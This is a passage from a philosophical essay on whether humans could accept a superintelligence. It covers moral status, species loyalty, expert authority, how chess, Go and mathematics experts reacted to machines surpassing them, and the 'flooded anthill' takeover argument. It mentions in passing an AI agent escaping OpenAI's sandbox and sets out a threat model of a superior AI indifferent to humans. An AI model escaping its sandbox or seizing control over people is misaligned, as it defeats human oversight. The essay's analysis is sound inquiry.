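The threshold view also has trouble with human beings who have severe cognitive disabilities. Some of them lack the capacities that are supposed to confer full status, although nearly everyone believes it would be wrong to sacrifice them. Jeff McMahan explains in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that philosophers brought these people into the debate to show that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent. A threshold low enough to include every human being also includes many animals, and a higher one excludes some human beings. A superintelligence might propose a threshold higher still, and people would have to justify setting it at the level that suits them.

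Even if crossing a threshold raises a being's status, there could be another threshold further up. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that there probably is one. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more, so he thought it reasonable to expect a status above that of persons. People can't say what that status would require, but Agar held that beings who lack a status can never adequately describe what it takes to have it. He concluded that people should avoid actions that risk creating beings of higher status.

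This is a short series to extrapolate from. Agar's point about description explains why people might not recognize a higher status if there is one, but they also wouldn't recognize one if there were none. The comparison with animals may also mislead, because a mouse can't describe the status of either mice or persons, while people can reason about both. People might therefore recognize an argument for a higher status even if they couldn't qualify for that status themselves.

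Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also rejected Buchanan's answer, but he was less worried about the result. He reasoned that people might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without ending up worse off. A being entitled to sacrifice people in some emergency might never face one, and might treat them very well in the meantime. This would be some comfort to people who cared only about how their lives went, but less to those who minded that another being was entitled to sacrifice them at all.

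A machine might have stronger claims than people even if its moral status were the same. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gets far more happiness from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize total happiness, because the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that people could end up building something similar. A digital mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, for example, could live through a thousand years of experience in one year. They called a mind that gets unusually much well-being out of resources a "super-beneficiary", and one with a higher moral status than people a "super-patient". Buchanan's threshold rules out only super-patients, because a super-beneficiary would have more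 at stake than anyone else without needing a higher status.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggested that the conflict might be easy to settle. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and people received 0.01%, the digital minds would have nearly everything they could want, and people might still be much richer than they are today, because digital minds would have greatly increased the total. The compromise depends on that growth and on someone being able to enforce people's share. It also covers only resources, so a being that deserved 99.99% of them would need a further argument to justify telling people how to live.

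### Loyalty to one's own species

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argued that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought that arguments about which beings matter more overlook this, and that human beings are simply more important to human beings. On his view, someone who sprays insecticide need not claim that the world is better with people flourishing in it than with insects flourishing, and he doubted that she could make sense of that claim. People already reason this way when they send help to human beings trapped in a burning building without asking how intelligent the victims are.

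He then imagined benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking aliens. They have had far more success than people in running peaceful societies, and have found that they need to run them because too much cultural independence causes instability. They offer to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expected people to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques.

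Williams argued that the collaborators' principles could commit them to more than they would like. They believe that the right principles are those that any rational being could share, and that people should give up whatever those principles don't justify. The aliens understand the principles better and know more history. They might conclude, fairly and with regret, that people will never improve and that this part of the universe would be better off without them. A collaborator who objected could not be sure that his reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

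Speaking of Research quotes this question in connection with malevolent Gorgons who attack the earth. Williams thought hostile aliens presented no ethical difficulty, because people would defend themselves and it would be crazy to stop and debate the attackers' rights. His question was about aliens with good intentions and good arguments.

Peter Singer, whose attack on speciesism was Williams's main target, replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009). He observed that people have often asked "Which side are you on?" in wars and persecutions to make any doubt look like treason. He thought it far-fetched that fair and well-informed judges could find no alternative to removing humanity, but he believed that if they were right, people should side with them. Williams's argument doesn't refute someone who accepts this conclusion, but it does show that accepting it means being willing to side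 against humanity.

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours human enhancement, raised other objections in an essay subtitled with a question about what people owe the gods. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, lists several of them and defends Williams. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism, relies on a disputable theory of what can count as a reason, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Williams had already tried to answer the comparison with racism. He argued that when racists have to justify themselves, they make further claims, usually false, about what other races can do, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such claims. He conceded that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

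Loyalty gives people a reason to resist a superior ruler, but it doesn't show that the ruler is in the wrong. If people may legitimately put their own kind first, presumably aliens may too, and the result is a conflict with no agreed judge. Williams noticed that many people disapprove of group loyalty in those who dominate but sympathize with it, up to a point, in those who are dominated. People dominate insects but would not dominate a superintelligence, so a loyalty that looks like prejudice against insects could look like self-defence against a superintelligence. Williams left open whether there is a good reason for this difference in attitude.

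### Whether ordinary people rank beings by intelligence

Experiments support Williams's description of how people think, with some qualifications. In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and kept 1,919 after attention and comprehension checks. Most of the questions were about whom to help when only one of two individuals can be helped.

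In one of the studies, researchers told 253 participants about real work on enhancing human cognition and suggested that scientists might one day use it on chimpanzees. They then presented a series of pairs and asked whom participants should save from a fatal disease. Each human or chimpanzee had mental capacities at the level of an animal, at the level of a typical human, or above the human level. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal capacities, 70.0% of participants favoured the human and 3.1% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, 53.3% still favoured the human, but 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee and 17.8% thought it equally right to save either.

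So many people seem to give a being higher moral status if it is more intelligent, although for most of them being human still matters more. But the figures for the more capable chimpanzees combine three comparisons, and only one of these compared a chimpanzee with superhuman capacities with a typical human. The other two involved a human with the capacities of an animal, so participants might be more or less willing to rank a superior being above themselves than the average suggests.

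The same participants also chose between pairs of humans. 51.4% favoured the one with greater mental capacities, which fits badly with the idea that every person has the same status, and 47.4% thought it equally right to save either. These figures also combine several levels of capacity. In an earlier study in the series, which compared only humans with impaired capacities, 67.2% thought it equally right to save either. Participants in both studies gave mental capacity more weight when they compared two chimpanzees than when they compared two humans. They seem to rank animals roughly by mental capacity, but to treat humans more as if everyone above some threshold had equal status.

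Caviola and colleagues also invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, whose typical members are about as intelligent as people. In a study with 559 participants, people on average favoured a human over an Atlan, except when the Atlan had advanced capacities and the human had only basic ones. The average answer was then almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which meant tossing a coin to decide.

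Another 214 participants judged what a rescuer ought to do when a human and an equally capable Atlan both needed help. Of those who read about a human rescuer, 55.8% thought he should save the human. Of those who read about an Atlan rescuer, 40.1% thought he should save the Atlan and 13.6% thought he should save the human, while the rest preferred a coin toss. A large minority therefore granted aliens the same kind of loyalty to their own species that Williams claimed for people. The difference between the two groups suggests that some participants also think human beings are worth more, whoever the rescuer is.

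The preference for humans doesn't seem to rest only on beliefs about animals' minds. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that beliefs about intelligence and sentience didn't fully explain why people valued some species less. The preference also seems to grow with age. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that children give humans less priority over animals than adults do, which fits Freud's remark that children have to learn to look down on other species.

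The participants in *Humans first* answered questions about imaginary rescues involving Atlans and enhanced chimpanzees, and their answers may not predict how they would act. The studies also left out machines, and other experiments have found a bias against robots with human capacities. Most importantly, the participants decided only whom to save, and someone who would save a brilliant chimpanzee before an ordinary human might still refuse to let the chimpanzee run the country.

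### Knowing better and being in charge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how knowing better could give someone authority. According to *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is normally legitimate when people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. On this account, authority is a service to those who obey, and its directives should be based on their reasons, including their duties to other people, rather than on the authority's own wishes. Intelligence alone confers no authority, but an intelligent being could have a great deal of it by helping people act better on their reasons.

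Suppose that a superintelligence tells Ana, who is nineteen and wants to be a violinist, to become a hydrologist instead. It has taken into account her love of music, her need to earn a living and her wish to be useful. Suppose also that nine in ten people like her who do as it tells them are still glad of the choice at fifty, compared with four in ten who choose for themselves.

On Raz's account, these figures are a strong argument for obedience. Raz held that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it is based on, roughly as an arbitrator's decision replaces the arguments of the two sides. Ana should therefore not weigh the instruction against her love of the violin, because the superintelligence has already taken that love into account and she would be counting it twice. If she obeys only when she agrees, she loses most of the benefit and falls back towards the four in ten.

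But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A career may well be such a matter, though the dose of a heart drug is not. He valued personal autonomy, which he described as being part author of one's own life, and someone who lets a machine choose her life's work is less the author of hers. Nozick had a similar worry about imaginary machines that would give people any experience, character or achievement they wanted. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". On this reading, the superintelligence could have authority over Ana's medicines but not her career, however good its record was with both.

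The record may also be less informative than it looks. Ana can't follow the superintelligence's reasoning, so she has to judge it by results, as the heart patient judges his cardiologist. But a system that can find the career that suits her might also be able to make her content with one that doesn't. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to breed slaves who were happy with their lot, and their happiness would plainly not answer the question. If the superintelligence had influenced what people were glad of at fifty, Ana could learn little from the nine in ten about whether it had served their reasons or replaced them. Raz later required that people be able to know when an authority meets his conditions, and a superintelligence might fail this requirement even if it met all the others.

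David Estlund, an American political philosopher, would object even if Ana could be certain the advice was sound. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. His answer to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If Ana takes up the violin against excellent advice, she may be foolish, but she does not seem to have wronged anyone. The superintelligence could fairly tell her that she will regret it, but could not fairly bar her from the conservatory.

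A follower of Raz could reply that this makes too much of the difference between advice and authority. If Ana has most reason to do what the superintelligence tells her, she gains nothing worth having from the freedom to do otherwise. But people do value that freedom. A man who ignores his dentist's instructions usually has every reason to follow them, yet the dentist has no right to force him to. Estlund seems right that expertise alone does not give someone a right to command, and Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves probably supplies part of what is missing.

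The case changes if the superintelligence assigns careers to a whole country. Suppose hospitals are short of nurses and patients die when too few people train. Ana's refusal could now harm others, and an authority of the kind Raz describes would help her act on her reasons, which include her duties to them. Estlund replies that any such authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks rule by experts fails this test, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and may suspect the best-educated candidates of biases that nobody has identified.

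Estlund's objection may have less force against a superintelligence's competence than against a human expert's, but more force against its intentions. If a superintelligence correctly predicted nursing shortages for thirty years, it would be hard for people to reasonably deny that it was good at predicting them. They could still reasonably doubt its aims, which would be harder to check than a human official's because the official shares most of his needs with the people he governs.

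Estlund thinks authority doesn't always require actual consent. If an aeroplane has crashed and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded, he must do as she says, because it would be wrong of him to refuse her the authority. A superintelligence directing the evacuation of a flooded city might have authority for the same reason. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, and it never covered matters such as the passenger's career. People who wanted a superintelligence to decide more than this could vote to let it and take the power back at a later election. If they gave the power away for good, their vote would also bind people not yet born.

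## What happened to players and mathematicians whom machines surpassed

Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence, but several groups of experts have seen machines surpass them at what they do best: chess grandmasters in 1997, Go professionals in 2016 and research mathematicians during 2026. Their reactions are better evidence about comfort than people's answers to hypothetical questions about chimpanzees, because these experts had built their lives around the skill.

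Machines outsmarted the chess and Go players in the strict sense. A program and its opponent can't both win, and the program wins by predicting the opponent's replies better than the opponent predicts its moves. Mathematicians struggle with a problem rather than an opponent, so an AI system that proves a theorem before they do has surpassed them without outsmarting them. Even so, the mathematicians' first reactions have, if anything, been more anguished than the players'.

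### Chess after Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov had been world champion for more than eleven years when he played Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in New York in May 1997. He had won their first match the year before. This time he won one game, lost two and drew three. In the last game he allowed a violent attack and resigned after 19 moves. He told reporters that he was ashamed of his play and that the machine hadn't proved anything. He was also suspicious of some of its best moves because they didn't look to him like a computer's. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* reports that in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017) he remembers being "in shock, exhausted, and bitter". Friedel, who was on his team, still calls the loss traumatic in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026).

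Being surpassed was probably only part of what troubled Kasparov about losing to Deep Blue. The machine wasn't clearly the better player, and Kasparov has since said that he was probably stronger, according to Computerworld's *AI's most famous loser shares thoughts on its future*. He had thrown away a match he thought he could have won, which *Newsweek* had billed as "The Brain's Last Stand", and IBM then retired the machine without giving him a rematch. People who lose to a chess program on a phone today have none of these grievances, and hardly any of them seem to mind.

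Afterwards Kasparov went back to playing people, and he stayed at the top of the world rankings until he retired from professional chess in 2005. In 1998 he played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer, a form of chess he had promoted. He eventually gave IBM's scientists full credit, but he never came to admire their machine. In 2017 he told a hackers' conference that it had been "anything but intelligent", as The Independent reported. In *Deep Thinking* he compares it to a programmable alarm clock, and adds that losing to a ten-million-dollar alarm clock didn't make him feel any better. If he is typical, learning that a machine doesn't really think does little to console people who lose to it, as Anders's idea of Promethean shame would suggest.

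Kasparov now seems fairly relaxed about machines in general. In a *Washington Post* interview that Friedel excerpts, he describes the machine as an amplifier of good and bad, and says the danger comes from people, who "still have a monopoly on evil". His view is a good reason to be comfortable with a chess program, which has no aims outside the game, but a weaker reason to be comfortable with an AI agent like the one that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox.

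Kasparov's successors have faced a much bigger gap. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of the available points. Friedel puts the best programs at about 3600. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which makes *D* 718, so Carlsen at his peak could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Friedel reports an expert's view that a champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. A reader had commented that the champion would still outplay the strongest program if he had twice Kasparov's time and enough rest, because computers could never be smarter than the people who invented them. Some people evidently still hold the objection that Turing called "heads in the sand", 29 years after machines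 won at chess.

The superiority of machines has not put people off chess. Chess.com, the largest site for playing it, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025, though many of those accounts must be dormant, so the number of regular players is far smaller. People also like to watch other people play. Levy Rozman, who is not a grandmaster, has millions of subscribers on YouTube, and most of them presumably own a phone that could beat him. Programs play much better chess in tournaments of their own, but few people follow them. Machines probably contributed little to the boom in chess, which came more than twenty years after Deep Blue and owed a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

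### Go after AlphaGo

People stayed ahead of machines for almost two decades longer at Go, in which two players surround territory on a board with 361 points. Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 international titles and expected to beat AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, when they met in Seoul in March 2016. He lost four games out of five. He apologised for being powerless, and said during the match that Lee Sedol had lost but humanity had not. According to CNN (2019), his one win was still the only game anyone had won against AlphaGo in competition.

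Lee Sedol retired from Go in November 2019, at the age of 36. CNN quotes him as saying that even if he became number one through frantic effort, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". By then he thought even his win against AlphaGo had probably come from a bug in the program. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of this had vanished since AI appeared. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he had also stopped enjoying the game.

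Lee could have kept trying to be the best human player, but he decided it wasn't worth the effort. He kept his freedom and his fame, and AlphaGo had no power over him away from the board. His case suggests that loss of rank alone can take the pleasure out of a life's work, as Turing expected. But this is only one case, and AI may not have been the only cause. Younger Koreans had overtaken him, and he had been in a dispute with the professional players' association since 2016. He doesn't seem to have rejected machines either. He played his farewell match against another Go program, and in 2025 he took a teaching post at a South Korean technical university.

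Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player in the world, boasted in 2016 that AlphaGo couldn't beat him. In May 2017 it beat him in all three games they played. Ke, who was 19, wept during the last game and said that the program had become like a god of Go. He then won about twenty games in a row against people, and later several more world titles. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 before Ke or Lee Sedol played it. He became an adviser to DeepMind's team and said that the program had made him see the game in a new way. Ke and Fan both stayed in Go, but Lee eventually gave up professional play.

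*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines what happened to the rest of the profession, using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning, and compared it with his chance if he had made the program's move instead. If his own move left him with a 47% chance and the program's would have given him 52%, for example, he had lost five percentage points. The comparisons required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 for every real move. The researchers also counted how often players made a novel move, meaning one that did not appear earlier in the records.

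The quality of professional play had changed little for decades, but it improved significantly once superhuman programs existed. Novel moves also became more common and became associated with better decisions, which suggests that players were abandoning habits that had been holding them back.

Shin and colleagues say only that the programs may have caused this, since nobody assigned some professionals to study with a program and others to study without one. They also used a program to judge the moves, so a player who memorises a program's openings scores well whether or not he understands them. The first person to copy such a move may even get credit for novelty. Lee's complaint about creativity is therefore compatible with the finding, because professionals can be making better and more original moves than ever even if many of those moves come from a machine. Many professionals follow their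 programs closely, and fans of Shin Jin-seo, the strongest player of the 2020s, call him "Shintelligence" because his moves match the computer's so often.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that the professionals improved when they could observe a program's reasoning, such as the continuations it calculated and how it rated each one. Studying its moves alone seems to have helped them little. People may find it easier to live with a superior machine if they can learn from it, which apparently requires seeing its reasoning as well as its answers.

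### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems overtook mathematicians much faster. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that leading models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023 but came close to the best school pupils in competitions in 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In July an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude had found a counterexample to another old conjecture. Soon after, OpenAI announced that a version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems.

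On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the result covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

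OpenAI published the proof with a translation into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The translation passed the check, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) generally believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. Mathematicians had the machine's answer but not its reasoning in a form they could use, roughly like a Go player who sees only AlphaGo's moves.

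On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with proofs or partial proofs for about 372 open problems. About 300 had passed formal verification, according to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026), but people still had to check many of the other claims. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Bigganchinta's Bengali-language report *বিশ্বজুড়ে গণিতবিদেরা কেন কাঁদছেন*.

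The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released with Claude in November has been checked more thoroughly. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in its file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers from the Lean community therefore compared the statement with the standard version and found that they matched. Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified all 175,187 files of the proof and found that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It considers awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and the solution has won general acceptance.

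Mathematicians can now be almost certain that the hypothesis is true without knowing why it is true. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

### How the mathematicians took it

In July, a reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia and was surprised by how many were optimistic. A fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and expected it to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, was much gloomier. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematics very soon, and was about to join OpenAI's safety team. Scientific American reported that Terence Tao, who won the medal in 2006, told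 the congress that AI had brought on "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

Daily Maverick collected far darker reactions in October. On the night OpenAI released its manuscripts, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin cried so hard that he woke his daughter. The model had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel felt stabbed in the back because the questions that had guided his career for 46 years were gone. Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on a conjecture and was making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the group to archaeologists who are slowly uncovering a dinosaur when a rich company dynamites the site, hands them the bones and drives away.

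Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem. Tao similarly said that nobody can unhear a spoiler.

The day after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov could have started a new game that was as open as ever, but a mathematician can't reopen a problem once she knows how it was solved. She can look for another one, but then she has to wonder whether a machine will solve it first. This may be why mathematicians seem to be suffering more than players who lost matches to machines.

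Some of the distress was about money and careers. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and Tristan Humbert spent the morning redrafting the research plan for his job applications. Many mathematicians were also angry at how OpenAI had behaved. In September, 25 Fields medallists had complained in a signed statement of "misaligned goals" between the AI companies and mathematicians, and OpenAI then released hundreds more results without warning. These are grievances against people, and a more considerate company could have avoided some of them, though it could hardly have prevented the spoiler.

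Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who writes popular books about mathematics, described a different loss. According to Bigganchinta, he said that mathematicians had been able to see themselves as people who discover things and give them to the world, and that this identity was changing. He broke down in interviews, but he also said he was sometimes excited. Other mathematicians also had mixed feelings. According to International Business Times Australia, James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" that the Riemann hypothesis had been settled but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* of feeling as if a mountain always visible from the bedroom window had disappeared overnight.

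Alpöge may be the happiest of the mathematicians whom machines have surpassed. In the note announcing his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, he says that he and Claude "have had a great time together", and that near the end Claude outpaced him and "flew, and danced, and sparkled", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He writes about being surpassed as a proud teacher might write about a pupil. But he has consolations that Valette lacks, because he works for the company that made Claude and his name is on a famous proof.

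It is hard to tell how widespread these feelings are. Contented mathematicians have little reason to write to a website full of grieving testimonies. The optimists in Philadelphia had not yet seen the autumn's results, and some of them would surely answer differently now.

### Whether anything is left worth doing

These people fear in part that nothing they do will matter once a machine can do it better. The philosopher Bernard Suits offered an answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without such rules there would be no game. Suits argued that people would still have games to play in a utopia where machines supplied everything they needed and every question already had an answer.

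One inhabitant of this utopia, William Seeker, wants to spend his life looking for the truth. He can do so as long as he doesn't ask the machines, but this makes his research a game, like doing a crossword without looking at the solution.

Chess players have lived in a small version of this utopia for about twenty years. Anyone can look up an excellent move on a phone, but players agree not to do so until the game is over, and they regard consulting a program during play as the worst kind of cheating. Suits seems to have been right about them, though Lee's retirement from Go shows that a game can lose its appeal for someone who plays it superbly.

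Mathematicians could try Seeker's solution, but some don't want it. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire says he is going through a "profound spiritual crisis". For him, learning mathematics is closely tied to discovery and creation. Seeker can ignore answers that already exist, but he can't believe he is adding to them. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, Hampshire asks whether authors would go on writing if Borges's fictional Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, existed.

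Suits foresaw this reaction. Near the end of the book, his hero, the Grasshopper, worries that most people would not want to spend their lives playing games, and would not find life worth living unless they could believe they were doing something useful. Chess players had no such belief to lose because they always knew that chess was a game, but mathematicians thought they were doing something more. The evidence so far therefore fits both Suits's hope and the Grasshopper's worry.

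Seeker also doesn't need to earn a living. Universities and governments fund mathematicians partly because they expect new results, and it isn't clear who would pay thousands of people to rediscover results a machine has already produced.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, and Sven Nyholm argue that to achieve something, a person must produce a good result through her own skill and effort, so the more a machine contributes, the less she has achieved.

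Alpöge is a good test of this account. According to Hindustan Times, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how long the series had to be. By Danaher's standard, his achievement is real but much smaller than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to give him its prize, whose rules predate AI. He doesn't seem unhappy about any of this, which suggests that people can be comfortable having achieved less, at least while they still have a share in the result.

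Chess machines took hardly any achievement away from chess players, since a world title ranks a person against other people. John Danaher suggests in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that games could be one of the main places where people still achieve things. The Go player Lee Sedol evidently saw it differently, because he wanted to be the best player of any kind and leading the human rankings no longer meant that.

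Noahpinion gives a less cheerful precedent in its author's great-uncle, who could multiply large numbers in his head faster than other people could type them into a calculator. Employers used to value people with this skill highly, but such people are now a curiosity. Machines could replace them because employers only wanted the answers, but machines can't replace chess players in the same way because spectators want to watch two people struggle.

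Research mathematicians are somewhere in between. If the point of their work was to establish theorems, they are in the position of the great-uncle. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, written by a mathematician of 45 years, denies that this was ever the whole point. It argues that mathematics is about understanding why proofs work and extending them to new contexts, and that over the past century mathematicians came to attach too much prestige to the proofs themselves. In Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University agrees, describing published theorems as a "residue" and arguing that AI has merely called the profession's bluff.

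This is encouraging for mathematicians who like to explain things, though a profession that has just lost its lead in proving theorems has some motive to believe it. Unreadable proofs do create work for people who can make sense of them. But an AI system that writes badly today may write well in a few years, and students might then prefer its explanations too.

People would still have to do the understanding themselves. *Millennium Pastimes* (Alberto, 2026) attributes to Tao the view that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, and that a proof loses much of its value without that struggle. On this view, mathematics is like exercise, because people don't get fit by watching a machine lift weights.

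Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which people lose even this comfort, because technology has reached its limits and made them redundant in their leisure as well as at work. A pill could replace exercise, and a machine that altered the brain directly could perhaps replace studying. Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves artificial purposes and give purposes to one another, as when a woman wants her brother, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

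The popularity of chess supports this last idea, because Carlsen's fans would not accept a stronger player in his place. Mathematics offers less support so far. Few people have ever cared as much about who proved a theorem as about whether it was true, though a student may want to learn from a particular teacher.

Bostrom also discusses technology that would remove boredom or a sense of futility directly. It could presumably have ended Lee's disenchantment with Go and made him comfortable again without changing anything he had complained about. That would be a solution only if his distress was itself the problem, rather than a correct response to one.

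### Losing at one thing and losing at everything

Deep Blue could only play chess. Kasparov remained better than any machine at writing, arguing and most other things, and he turned to politics when he retired. Mathematicians who lose their lead in proving theorems can still turn to explaining them. A superintelligence would be better at those things too, leaving people with almost no other pursuit in which they could still excel. The experience of players who had other pursuits may therefore make being surpassed at nearly everything look easier than it would be.

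The programs also gained no power over the people they beat. AlphaGo defeated Lee at Go, but it could not decide where he lived or whether he retired. The experience of chess and Go players is therefore some evidence of how people respond to losing rank, but almost none of how they respond to losing control. OpenAI did affect mathematicians' careers, but people made the decision to publish 722 manuscripts overnight, and mathematicians could criticise and perhaps persuade them. About two weeks before the release, OpenAI had announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians, as NPR reports, but had ruled out taking the group's advice on how fast to proceed.

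People who adapt badly are also easy to overlook. Lee's retirement made headlines because he was famous. Newspapers would not have covered a fifteen-year-old trainee who gave up Go in 2017 because it no longer seemed worth the sacrifice. The data of Shin and colleagues would not include the trainee either, since they contain only the moves of active professionals. Chess.com's count of 200 million members also leaves out anyone who lost interest in chess and never signed up.

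Time may help the mathematicians, as it seems to have helped Kasparov, whose more generous view of IBM took years to form. The mathematicians' testimonies come from the first days or weeks, and experiments on losing to a robot usually record how people feel within minutes. But Kasparov had to get used to one defeat, in a game that stayed the same afterwards. Mathematicians have had a new shock nearly every month since July, and they can no longer be the first to solve the problems that machines have solved.

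## How well the comparison with insects holds

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces a 2015 session in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions about AI on Reddit. A teacher of AI asked Hawking how he would describe his views to students who expected evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project might flood an anthill without hating ants, and that he didn't want humanity to end up in the ants' position. In another answer he said that machines able to improve their own design might surpass people by more than people surpass snails.

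Bostrom had made a similar comparison with gorillas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on themselves, and he thought humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used the comparison to pose his "gorilla problem", which is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The neuroscientist Sam Harris returned to ants in a 2016 TED talk, saying that people mostly leave them alone but destroy them without a qualm to put up a building. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter by the computer scientist Conitzer for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, reverses the comparison and imagines human beings who serve ants.

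The gorilla comparison is about dependence. Mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and have since recovered to more than 1,000. People caused both the decline and the recovery, and the gorillas had no say in either. The insect comparison adds that the superior party wouldn't much care. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. The gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people could be as large as the gap between people and insects.
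2. A gap that large would give the superintelligence power over people.
3. A being with that much power over others is indifferent to them.
4. People would therefore fare as insects do.

Hawking said only that people would be in trouble if the machine's goals didn't match theirs, so he would not have accepted the premise about indifference as it stands. But his story of the flooded anthill is easy to mistake for the whole argument.

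### How large the gap could be

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no intelligence could be as far above people as people are above insects. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls human beings "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares brains to computers, which differ in speed and capacity but can all run the same programs, given enough memory and time. Deutsch argues that brains are universal in this way too, and that people, unlike other animals, can also create new explanations without limit. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could make up for that by using computers and taking more time. On this view ants fall below a threshold that people have already crossed, and there is no higher one, as with Buchanan's threshold for moral status.

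Even if Deutsch is right, speed alone could put people in serious difficulty. If a superintelligence thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, a plan it worked out in two days would take a person nearly 55 years. People could eventually understand the plan, but that would help them little if it was directed against them.

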